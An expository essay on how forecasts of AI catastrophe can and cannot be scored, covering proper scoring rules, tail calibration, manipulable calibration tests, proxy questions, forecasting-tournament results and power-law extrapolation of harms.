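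Before any disaster has happened, scores are biased toward low forecasts, because no proper score ranks a higher forecast above a lower one in a record with no events. Anyone who has said that the risk of AI catastrophe is zero therefore has the best possible score so far. If a catastrophe happens, whoever gave the highest probability will have the best score instead, so both rankings would depend on a single outcome.

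### Properties of the tail that no score can check

Some forecasters give a full distribution, such as the probability of every possible number of deaths from AI accidents in a year. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that a proper score cannot show whether a forecast is right about certain properties of the distribution's extreme end.

Suppose that in truth AI accidents can never kill more than a million people in a year. Call this distribution *G*. A second distribution, *F*, allows up to 8 billion deaths. Now let a forecaster mix the two, giving a weight λ to *F* and 1 − λ to *G*. However small λ is, the worst case in the mixture is 8 billion. But the mixture's expected score is worse than that of the true distribution by at most

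λ/(1 − λ) × (the amount by which *G* would score worse than *F* if *F* were true).

If that last amount is finite, the forecaster can make the difference in scores as small as they like by reducing λ. For any number of questions, some forecast gets the worst case wrong by a factor of 8,000, and the tester will almost certainly fail to catch it. The theorem covers every proper score whose averages are finite. It also applies to the rate at which probabilities fall as events get larger, because a mixture's tail eventually falls at the same rate as the component whose tail falls more slowly.

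Asking for the worst case directly doesn't help, because the worst case isn't elicitable, meaning that no score makes its true value the unique best answer on average. Suppose such a score existed. On average, "one million" would have to score better than "8 billion" if *G* is true, and worse if *F* is true. The difference between their average scores changes linearly with λ, so it is zero for some mixture of *F* and *G*. The two answers tie for that mixture, but "8 billion" is correct for every mixture and should score better.

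Expected shortfall has the same problem, but pairing it with value-at-risk solves it. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of additional quantities solves the problem for the worst case. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using a collection of scores doesn't help either.

The theorem does not apply to the probability of passing a fixed threshold. That probability is the average of a variable that equals 1 if the threshold is passed and 0 otherwise, and the Brier score is proper for it. For example, forecasts on "Will AI kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2050?" can be scored, and with enough similar questions, a tester could check them.

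Suppose *F* gives a 10% chance of more than 800 million deaths in a year. With λ at 1%, the mixture gives that outcome a probability of 0.1%, which a tester could reject as too high after about 3,000 independent questions without an event. With λ at one in a million, the probability is one in 10 million, and the test would take 30 million questions. The obstacle to testing forecasts of AI catastrophe is therefore too few outcomes, rather than the theorem. Brehmer and Strokorb also warn that a valid score doesn't guarantee large enough samples in practice.

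### Tail calibration

As a partial remedy, Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration separately for outcomes above a high threshold. Their method tests how often outcomes exceed the threshold and by how much.

Suppose a forecaster gives a distribution for deaths from industrial accidents in each of 5,000 regions, and the stated chances of more than 100 deaths add up to 20 across regions. If 30 regions pass that threshold, the occurrence ratio is 30/20 = 1.5, so death tolls this high were 50% more common than forecast. The ratio should approach 1 as the threshold rises.

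To test severity, let *F*(*x*) be the stated probability of at most *x* deaths. For each region where the toll *y* exceeds the threshold *t*, the tester calculates

*z* = (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

This is the forecaster's probability that the toll would be at most *y*, given that it exceeded *t*. If the forecasts of severity are right, *z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about three of the 30 regions should have a *z* above 0.9. If 12 do, the forecaster has understated how bad large accidents get.

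Testers need to check forecasts of both the frequency and the size of large accidents, because a forecaster can describe the size perfectly and still be wrong about the frequency by any factor. They also can't rely on some common checks of overall calibration, because two opposite biases can cancel out over the whole range of outcomes but not in the tail, as in an example from Allen and colleagues.

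The remedy is partial because the definition concerns ever higher thresholds, where data run out as they do for banks' models at extreme levels. Allen and colleagues use a million simulated outcomes in some of their clearest demonstrations. A tester could check forecasts of AI catastrophes at thresholds that accidents have already passed, but good results there would not show that the forecasts are right at 800 million deaths.

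Another weakness of the basic test is that a forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution can pass it. In one example, a hidden factor determined how large outcomes were likely to be, and a forecaster who ignored it still passed. Dividing the outcomes into three groups according to the factor exposed the problem. Allen and colleagues suggest comparing rival forecasters in a similar way, by checking whether a forecast stays calibrated when the tester also takes the other forecasters' information into account.

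### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing the long-run frequencies. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. Journals repeatedly rejected the paper, saying that the result "cannot be true", according to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2023).

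The method requires the forecaster to choose partly at random, which prevents an opponent from making every forecast wrong. If the forecaster followed a fixed rule, an opponent who controlled the weather could do this by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

Hart's proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and the opponent. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including how it randomizes, they could announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to a convenient value, and would be calibrated in the long run. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that, because the game is finite, a single randomized strategy is good against every opponent. This strategy guarantees an expected calibration error of at most 1/*N* after *N*³ days.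 Guaranteeing an expected error of at most ten percentage points takes 1,000 days, and guaranteeing at most one point takes a million.

Good calibration is much easier to fake when events are rare. If events happen 0.1% of the time, a forecaster who always says zero has a calibration error of only 0.1 percentage points from the start. A tester who looks at absolute errors will see an almost perfect record, even though the forecaster has called every event impossible.

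Other tests have similar weaknesses. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, considers an inspector who sees an endless series of forecasts and outcomes. For a very broad class of tests, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that a true expert always passes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, find that some tests avoid this problem, but they have to use forecasts that depend on data nobody has seen yet. For example, the inspector would ask both for tomorrow's forecast and for what the expert would say next week if it rained tomorrow. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that strategic forecasters cannot reliably pass and that is unlikely to fail a true expert.

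These results don't suggest that AIRO's models or the expert panel are faking. They show that a calibrated record alone is weak evidence of knowledge. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, therefore recommend testing experts by the Brier score, which is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group of identical forecasts. It is low if the forecaster has separated the questions where the event happens from those where it doesn't. No method for achieving calibration can guarantee this separation.

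Finley's tornado forecasts show the difference. In the first row of the table, a warning counts as a 100% chance of a tornado and "no tornado" counts as 0%. The last row instead uses how often tornadoes followed each forecast, which was 28% of the time after a warning and 0.85% after "no tornado".

| Forecasts | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's, as 100% or 0% | 0.0186 | 0.0153 | 0.0339 |
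| Always 0% | 0.0003 | 0.0179 | 0.0182 |
| Finley's, as 28% or 0.85% | 0 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |

Finley's tornado forecasts scored worse than always saying "no tornado" because they were too confident. Once the probabilities are corrected, his forecasts score better because he could tell dangerous days from safe ones.

The last row uses hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that in the long run a rival can do almost as well without it. The rival replaces each forecast with how often the event has happened after the same forecast in the past. Someone who knew nothing about tornadoes could have improved on Finley this way, so beating an expert's score isn't proof of independent knowledge either. This method works badly for rare events under the logarithmic score. If the first 300 events given a 1% chance don't happen, the method changes the next 1% forecast to zero, and the first event that does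 happen then brings an infinite penalty. Foster and Hart need a modified version for that score.

Rankings of expertise can also depend on the score. In their 2026 paper, Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who is calibrated by the Brier score is also calibrated by every other bounded proper score. This excludes the logarithmic score, which is unbounded. But they also give an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters who rank differently on refinement under the Brier score than under another proper score.

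Even so, comparing a forecaster with a rival can reveal a lot from few events. In the earlier example, one forecaster gave 0.5% to each of 1,000 questions, and a better-informed rival gave 0.1% to 800 of them and 2.1% to the other 200. Both expected five events, so a count of events could not separate them. If five happen, and four are among the 200 questions the rival put at 2.1%, the record is about 64 times as probable under the rival's forecasts as under the constant 0.5%. The logarithmic score reflects this ratio directly, while the total Brier penalties are close, at 4.92 for the rival and 4.98 for the constant forecast.

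This evidence comes from the rival's success in sorting many questions into more and less dangerous ones. AIRO and the expert panel each give only one probability for a catastrophe by 2050, so there is nothing to sort, and a tester has to compare their knowledge using their forecasts of other events.

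## Proxy questions and whether skill carries over

A proxy question is one that resolves soon or often and is used as evidence of skill on a question that does not. Nearly everything known about the accuracy of people and models that forecast AI catastrophe comes from proxies. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as one reason ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

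### What a proxy shares with its target

A proxy question can share four things with the target question: the forecaster, the subject, the size of the probability and the time horizon. The table compares three common kinds of proxy with the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050.

| Proxy | Forecaster | Subject | Size of probability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI benchmarks, such as whether a model will score 90% on a mathematics test by next December | Same | Partly shared: what AI can do, but not what harm it causes | Usually much larger | Months to a few years |
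| Rare events in other fields, such as whether a particular dam will fail this year | Same | Different | Can be the same | Usually a year or less |
| AI policy, such as whether a major government will restrict the release of a model | Same | Partly shared: how institutions respond to AI | Usually larger | One to a few years |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel a question of the last kind in the same round as the catastrophe question. Smaller AI incidents are a closer match in subject, but extrapolating from them raises separate problems.

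If a tester combines proxies, for example by choosing people who forecast both AI benchmarks and dam failures well, those people may be good at forecasting AI and at estimating small probabilities, but they may not be good at estimating small probabilities about AI. A careful forecaster of dam failures can start from the historical failure rate in decades of engineering records, but there is no such rate for AI catastrophe, so the forecaster has to reach a small number by reasoning alone.

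Near-term questions can also provide evidence about the world rather than about a forecaster's skill. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. One group put it at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The answer to such a question can be useful even if everyone forecasts it badly, whereas a proxy for skill is useful only if people who forecast it well also tend to forecast the target well.

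### A lesson from drug trials

Medical researchers face a similar choice when the outcome they care about is slow or rare. A trial may measure a surrogate endpoint that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting for deaths. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of them against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

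Irregular heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but a drug's effect on heartbeats did not predict its effect on deaths. To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome it stands in for. After enough of these trials, they can use the surrogate alone for similar drugs.

For forecasts, the equivalent condition is that skill on the proxy predicts skill on the target. Suppose we measure both kinds of skill in standard deviations from the average forecaster, and their correlation is *ρ*. Then

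expected skill on target = *ρ* × skill on proxy.

If the correlation *ρ* between skill on benchmark questions and skill on catastrophes is 0.3, a forecaster two standard deviations above average on the benchmark should be only 0.6 standard deviations above average on catastrophes. Benchmark skill would then explain 9% of the variance in people's skill at forecasting catastrophes. If *ρ* is 0, it would not help identify who forecasts catastrophes well.

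Estimating *ρ* to within about 0.2 takes roughly 100 forecasters whose skill on both proxy and target questions is known. But measuring skill on the target requires resolved target questions, thousands of them if the probabilities are around 0.1%, and anyone who had those would not need the proxy. Medicine avoids this problem because patients in some trials do die, so researchers can check a proxy against deaths in those trials and apply the result to the next one. Forecasters of AI catastrophe could validate a proxy only against other events that resolve, such as pandemics or industrial disasters, and would then have to assume that those are good proxies for AI catastrophe.

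A bad result on proxy questions is probably more informative than a good one. Someone who misreads questions, or whose 90% forecasts come true only half the time, will have the same problems with rare events. Avoiding those mistakes is necessary for a good forecast of AI catastrophe, but nobody knows how much more skill it takes.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the most direct attempt to link forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views on catastrophe. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear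 weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

The groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. So the tournament could detect a large difference in skill, but found none between superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields.

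Individual participants beat neither a rule that always predicts no change nor one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. This makes a short tournament a poor way to choose forecasters of catastrophes. The "no change" rule gives every catastrophe a probability of zero, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (Sempere, 2023) points out that this scores well until a catastrophe happens.

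The tournament also asked participants to estimate risks by 2100. The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and how high their long-run estimates were were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither optimists nor pessimists can therefore cite the better forecasters as support for their view.

The tournament can rule out a strong relationship but not a modest one, because the correlations are imprecise. Even with all 169 people included, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the short-run scores also makes any real relationship look weaker. If luck accounted for half the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.14.

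Once a yes-or-no question resolves, a person's score on it depends only on the probability they gave. So if short-run accuracy is unrelated to the probability people gave for an AI catastrophe by 2100, choosing the most accurate people would make little difference to the score on that question, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

Good forecasters chosen in different ways can disagree. Sempere notes that Samotsvety, a group with a strong short-term record, expected more transformative change from AI than the skilled forecasters recruited for the tournament did.

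The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The results will show whether accuracy on three-year forecasts predicts accuracy on eight-year forecasts, but not whether it predicts accuracy on 78-year forecasts.

### Forecasts of AI progress

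Four of the tournament's resolved outcomes concerned AI capabilities, and AI did better than most participants expected on all four. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the progress that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
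|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the participants did not have a general tendency to underestimate technology.

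An earlier experiment, run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, found a similar pattern. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated benchmark progress by the widest margins. In the second year, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, but superforecasters still expected too little progress.

The underestimates continued into 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts including Todd's own from the LEAP panel. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panellists gave lower forecasts, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem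 in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that only months earlier, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%.

Forecasts made shortly before the event were not always more reliable. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

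Other forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed AI Digest's survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a software-engineering benchmark (88% against 80.9%) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity benchmark (62% against 82%). Averaged over the survey's five benchmarks, about 81% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the true value, which is very close to perfect calibration. Because all the respondents were forecasting the same five outcomes, these intervals provide much less evidence of calibration than the same number of independent forecasts would.

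The forecasters were less accurate about the effects of AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem by a factor of about three.

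### Whether the surprises show miscalibration

Some experts told Alexander that forecasters do not have a special problem with AI. A good forecaster should sometimes be surprised, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen. Whether this reply is right depends on the number of surprises and the total number of forecasts.

Fisher's method can test whether chance explains the forecasters' four AI results. It multiplies the probabilities a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. For a calibrated forecaster, each of these probabilities should fall below 10% one time in ten, below 20% one time in five, and so on. The superforecasters' four probabilities multiply to about 0.00003. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would get a product this small only 0.8% of the time. The specialists' probabilities multiply to 0.002, which would happen 13% of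 the time. On this calculation, chance is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' results but a reasonable one for the specialists'.

However, the four outcomes all depended on the general pace of AI progress. If they were perfectly correlated, they would count as one observation, and it would be unremarkable for a single outcome to occur when superforecasters had given it a probability near their 9.7% average. The evidence against the superforecasters is therefore weaker than the 0.8% figure implies, though probably stronger than one outcome at 10% would be.

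Later misses help because they cover new periods, but lists of them are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to remember a 5% forecast that came true than the 19 similar ones that didn't. Suppose a forecaster is either calibrated or says 5% when the right figure is 15%. The solution of a Millennium problem that the forecaster had put at 5% triples the odds that the forecasts are too low. Several 5% forecasts of other AI breakthroughs that didn't happen would lower those odds again.

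Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey avoids this selection because it covers every question. Five of the survey's six measures of AI performance and revenue ended above the median forecast. If the questions were independent and the medians unbiased, there would be an 11% chance of five or more ending above the median. This result supports the same conclusion as the other evidence but would not be convincing alone.

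The record supports the view that superforecasters have underestimated AI capabilities, since they did so in the experiment of 2021–2023, in the 2022 tournament and again on the LEAP panel. These results are also the clearest evidence that skill does not automatically carry over. Alur and colleagues warn that superforecasting ability in one domain may not transfer to another, and here people chosen for exceptional accuracy on world events did worse on AI than specialists did.

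This doesn't tell us how to correct their forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody has measured how errors in forecasting capabilities relate to errors in forecasting deaths. Forecasters who expected too little from AI in mathematics may also expect too little harm, and that would be a reason to raise their figures. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Progress on benchmarks was faster than expected, but it did not produce equally surprising effects on the economy.

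The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the panellists who were most accurate on benchmark questions and examine their views on other topics. The AI Digest survey suggests that this may not narrow the disagreement much. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later (p = 0.39).

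### Seed questions

Cooke's Classical Model, an established method for combining expert judgements, tests every expert on proxy questions. Alongside the questions of interest, experts answer seed questions whose answers the analyst can check. Those who do well on the seed questions get more weight in the combined forecast.

*Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* (Hanea and Nane, 2019) says that analysts usually consider eight to ten seed questions enough for uncertain quantities. If an expert gives a range for each of ten quantities and is 90% sure that each range contains the true value, about one value should fall outside its range. If five do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a calibrated expert would miss five or more only 0.2% of the time. But if the ranges leave 5% at each end, an average of only 0.5 values should lie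 above the upper limits, so ten seed questions provide almost no evidence about how well the expert judges even the top 5%.

Testing an expert's probabilities for yes-or-no events takes far more questions. Cooke's method sorts the forecasts into bins, calculates the same statistic for each bin as Kupiec's test of bank models, and adds the results. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a total at least this large.

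The usual approximation for that probability works only when the bins contain enough events. Hanea and Nane quote the rule of thumb that, for a bin of *n* questions with stated probability *p*, both *np* and *n*(1 − *p*) should be at least four. A bin therefore needs at least 80 questions at a stated probability of 5%, 4,000 at 0.1%, and 40,000 at 0.01%. They propose a score that instead uses the exact distribution of the total number of events. This score can work with fewer questions, though it doesn't make up for a lack of events.

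The bins also hide differences between small probabilities. Hanea and Nane's example uses ten bins of equal width and treats every forecast up to 10% as 5%, so an expert who says 0.01% and one who says 9% get the same score. A study of AI catastrophe could use seed questions to identify overconfident experts, but not to choose between those two figures.

### Extending calibration from common to rare events

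A statistical model can connect ordinary forecasts to rare ones without a proxy for each small probability. The usual approach works with log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. They are 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10% and −9.21 at 0.01%. The tester fits a line to resolved questions:

log-odds of true probability = *a* + *b* × log-odds of stated probability.

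A calibrated forecaster has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.9, events given a 10% chance happen 12% of the time, a difference few people would notice. But events given a 0.01% chance happen 0.025% of the time, two and a half times as often as stated.

The slope is only an estimate. Suppose the tester finds *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, with a standard error of 0.1 in the slope. The standard error of the corrected log-odds is 0.1 times the forecast's distance from 50% in log-odds, which gives 0.92 for a forecast of 0.01%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.92, or about 1.8, in either direction. Since e^1.8 is about six, the interval runs from about one-sixth of the forecast odds to six times those odds.

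| Stated probability | Uncertainty in the odds, either way | 95% interval for the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Factor of 1.5 | 6.7% to 14.6% |
| 1% | Factor of 2.5 | 0.41% to 2.4% |
| 0.1% | Factor of 3.9 | 0.026% to 0.39% |
| 0.01% | Factor of 6.1 | 0.0016% to 0.061% |

Reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes about 230 independent questions if every forecast is either 10% or 90%, and about 660 if every forecast is either 30% or 70%. With roughly 1,600 questions forecast at 10% or 90%, the uncertainty at 0.01% would shrink to a factor of two. That seems like very few questions, since detecting a doubled rate directly at 0.01% takes 91,000.

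This method needs a shorter track record only because it assumes that the line stays straight where there are no data. Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated except for a 0.1% chance of completely misunderstanding how a system works, in which case the event happens half the time. Events given 10% would happen 10.04% of the time, a difference too small to detect in any realistic record. Events given 0.01% would happen 0.06% of the time, six times as often as stated. The tester would find a slope close to 1 and conclude that the small probabilities were about right. The interval in the table covers uncertainty about the slope but not this kind of error.

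### Accuracy over 25 years

Most track records also cover much shorter periods than forecasts of AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, which made superforecasters famous, looked one to six months ahead. It found older long-range forecasts hard to learn from because they were often vague and seldom included probabilities.

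*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, is a rare exception. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives the average Brier scores, where lower is better.

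| Horizon | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: "no change" | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Accuracy declined at longer horizons but did not disappear. For countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists had given an average probability of 72% and other forecasters 52%. Specialists on borders, however, had no advantage at any horizon.

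On questions about nuclear weapons, specialists had matched a rule of predicting "no change" after five years and clearly beaten it after ten. This is a reason for caution about the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where individuals did worse than the same rule after about three years. When forecasters correctly expect slow changes, it may take a decade for the changes to happen and their scores to improve.

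The sample is small, however, and only three countries changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main comparison between specialists and others treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations, although each country appears at three overlapping horizons and most appear in both years. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance".

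The study is even less informative about small probabilities. Forecasters had to choose from 0, 10%, 20% and so on, and to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of their judgements were zero.

In 1997 the forecasters also gave probabilities that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat, which is the study's closest match to AI catastrophe.

| Horizon | Nuclear specialists | Others |
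|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better scores because no nuclear war happened by 2022. If one had happened in the first ten years, they would have done worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues note that a single run of history cannot show whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller.

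The specialists' figures are also more consistent with each other. A 5% risk per decade, repeated ten times, gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40% over a century, which matches their average answer. The other group's 13% per decade would give 75%, but they said 42%. This is only a rough check, because averages hide differences between people and some may have expected the danger to decline. Trusting the specialists more, because of their record or their consistency, would barely change an estimate of the risk over the next century, since both groups put it at about 40%.

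## Estimating catastrophe from smaller harms and component failures

Analysts can also estimate the risk itself from events that are common enough to count, rather than testing forecasters on proxy questions. They can record how often smaller harms happen and extend the pattern to larger ones, or they can break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps. Both methods need far less data than a direct test because they use assumptions in place of data on actual catastrophes.

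### Extending the curve of severity

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations in a sample. Its standard method uses only the observations above a high threshold *u*. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed such a threshold approximately follow one family of curves, called generalized Pareto distributions. The analyst fits a curve from this family and extends it beyond the largest event on record. If very large events are relatively common, the far end of the curve is a power law:

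P(harm > *x*) = P(harm > *u*) × (*u*/*x*)^*α*.

The tail exponent *α* determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If *α* is 1, events at least ten times as large are a tenth as common, and if *α* is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 100 people happen once a year on average. An AI catastrophe, with 800 million deaths, is 8 million times as large as an incident that kills 100.

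| Tail exponent | Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1.2 | 1 in 190 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 23 billion |

The standard error of an estimated exponent is about *α*/√*k*, where *k* is the number of events above the threshold. After 100 incidents with at least 100 deaths each, an analyst who estimated an exponent of 1 would have a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2. The estimated yearly chance of catastrophe would then be uncertain by a factor of 24 in either direction. Reducing that to a factor of two would take about 2,000 such incidents. Scoring forecasts can't determine the exponent either, because proper scores can't be used to check reliably how fast a tail falls.

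The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, applies the method to terrorism, where the data are much better. Researchers had compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the tolls followed a power law across about three orders of magnitude. Extending the power law another seven orders of magnitude, to the whole human population, gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction within 50 years.

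titotal advises against taking that number very seriously. The exponent varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude those two slopes lead to answers that differ by a factor of about 30 billion. The line may also bend. If the true curve is a factor of 1.9 below the straight line at 1,000 deaths, which would be hard to notice with so few attacks of that size, and continues to bend at the same rate, it is a factor of 1,000 below the line at 10 billion.

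### Harm thresholds that could resolve soon

AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute's set of AI-generated forecasts, also covers harms well below catastrophe. They include forecasts of whether cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, such as cyber incidents, misalignment incidents and human-caused epidemics, will reach certain thresholds. Each threshold can be met by deaths or by an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which values a death at $2.2 million.

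Economic damage will probably reach such a threshold long before deaths do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, and the median expert on the LEAP panel expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly. At that rate, losses would total $220 billion in about three years, though only those from AI-related incidents would count. Reaching the threshold this way would provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of deaths.

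Other forecasts cover thresholds that may resolve within about five years.

| Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | 62% (LEAP experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
| Same event | 2031 | About 16% (LEAP experts) |
| AI malfunction leading to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% (Metaculus) |
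| AI malfunction leading to 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% (Metaculus) |

The 16% combines two answers from the median expert, a 62% chance that the event happens by 2050 and a one in four chance that, if it does, it happens by 2031.

The forecasts on Metaculus are hard to reconcile with the panel's. The last event in the table is more severe than the panel's in both deaths and damage, and it has to result from a malfunction, yet its probability is two and a half times as high. If nothing reaches the panel's threshold by the end of 2031, the odds favoring the panel over Metaculus should rise by a factor of at least 0.84/0.60, or 1.4. If something reaches the higher Metaculus threshold, the odds should shift much further toward Metaculus. The expert survey in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* differs from the panel even more. It put 18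 of 24 separate risks above 10% by 2030, but it also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

The two Metaculus forecasts also show how much an extrapolation can depend on the unit of harm. If events happen independently, an 80% chance of at least one implies 1.6 expected events, and a 40% chance implies 0.51. The second threshold is ten times the first when measured in deaths, which gives an exponent of 0.5 and about a 0.06% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2032. It is 200 times the first when measured in damage, which gives an exponent of only 0.22. Converting 800 million deaths into dollars at AIRO's rate then gives a 7% chance of catastrophe. AIRO's own forecast for 2030, 0.47%, is between these two estimates.

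Counts of real incidents would be a better basis than forecasts, but they also have problems. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI-related incidents rose 50% in a year. Some of that increase may come from more people using AI and more journalists writing about it, so it does not show that each use has become more dangerous. The AI Incident Database describes software that uses reports of each incident to score its severity on a rating scale. These scores can rank incidents, but fitting a severity curve requires numbers of deaths or dollars lost.

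### When large harms have a different cause

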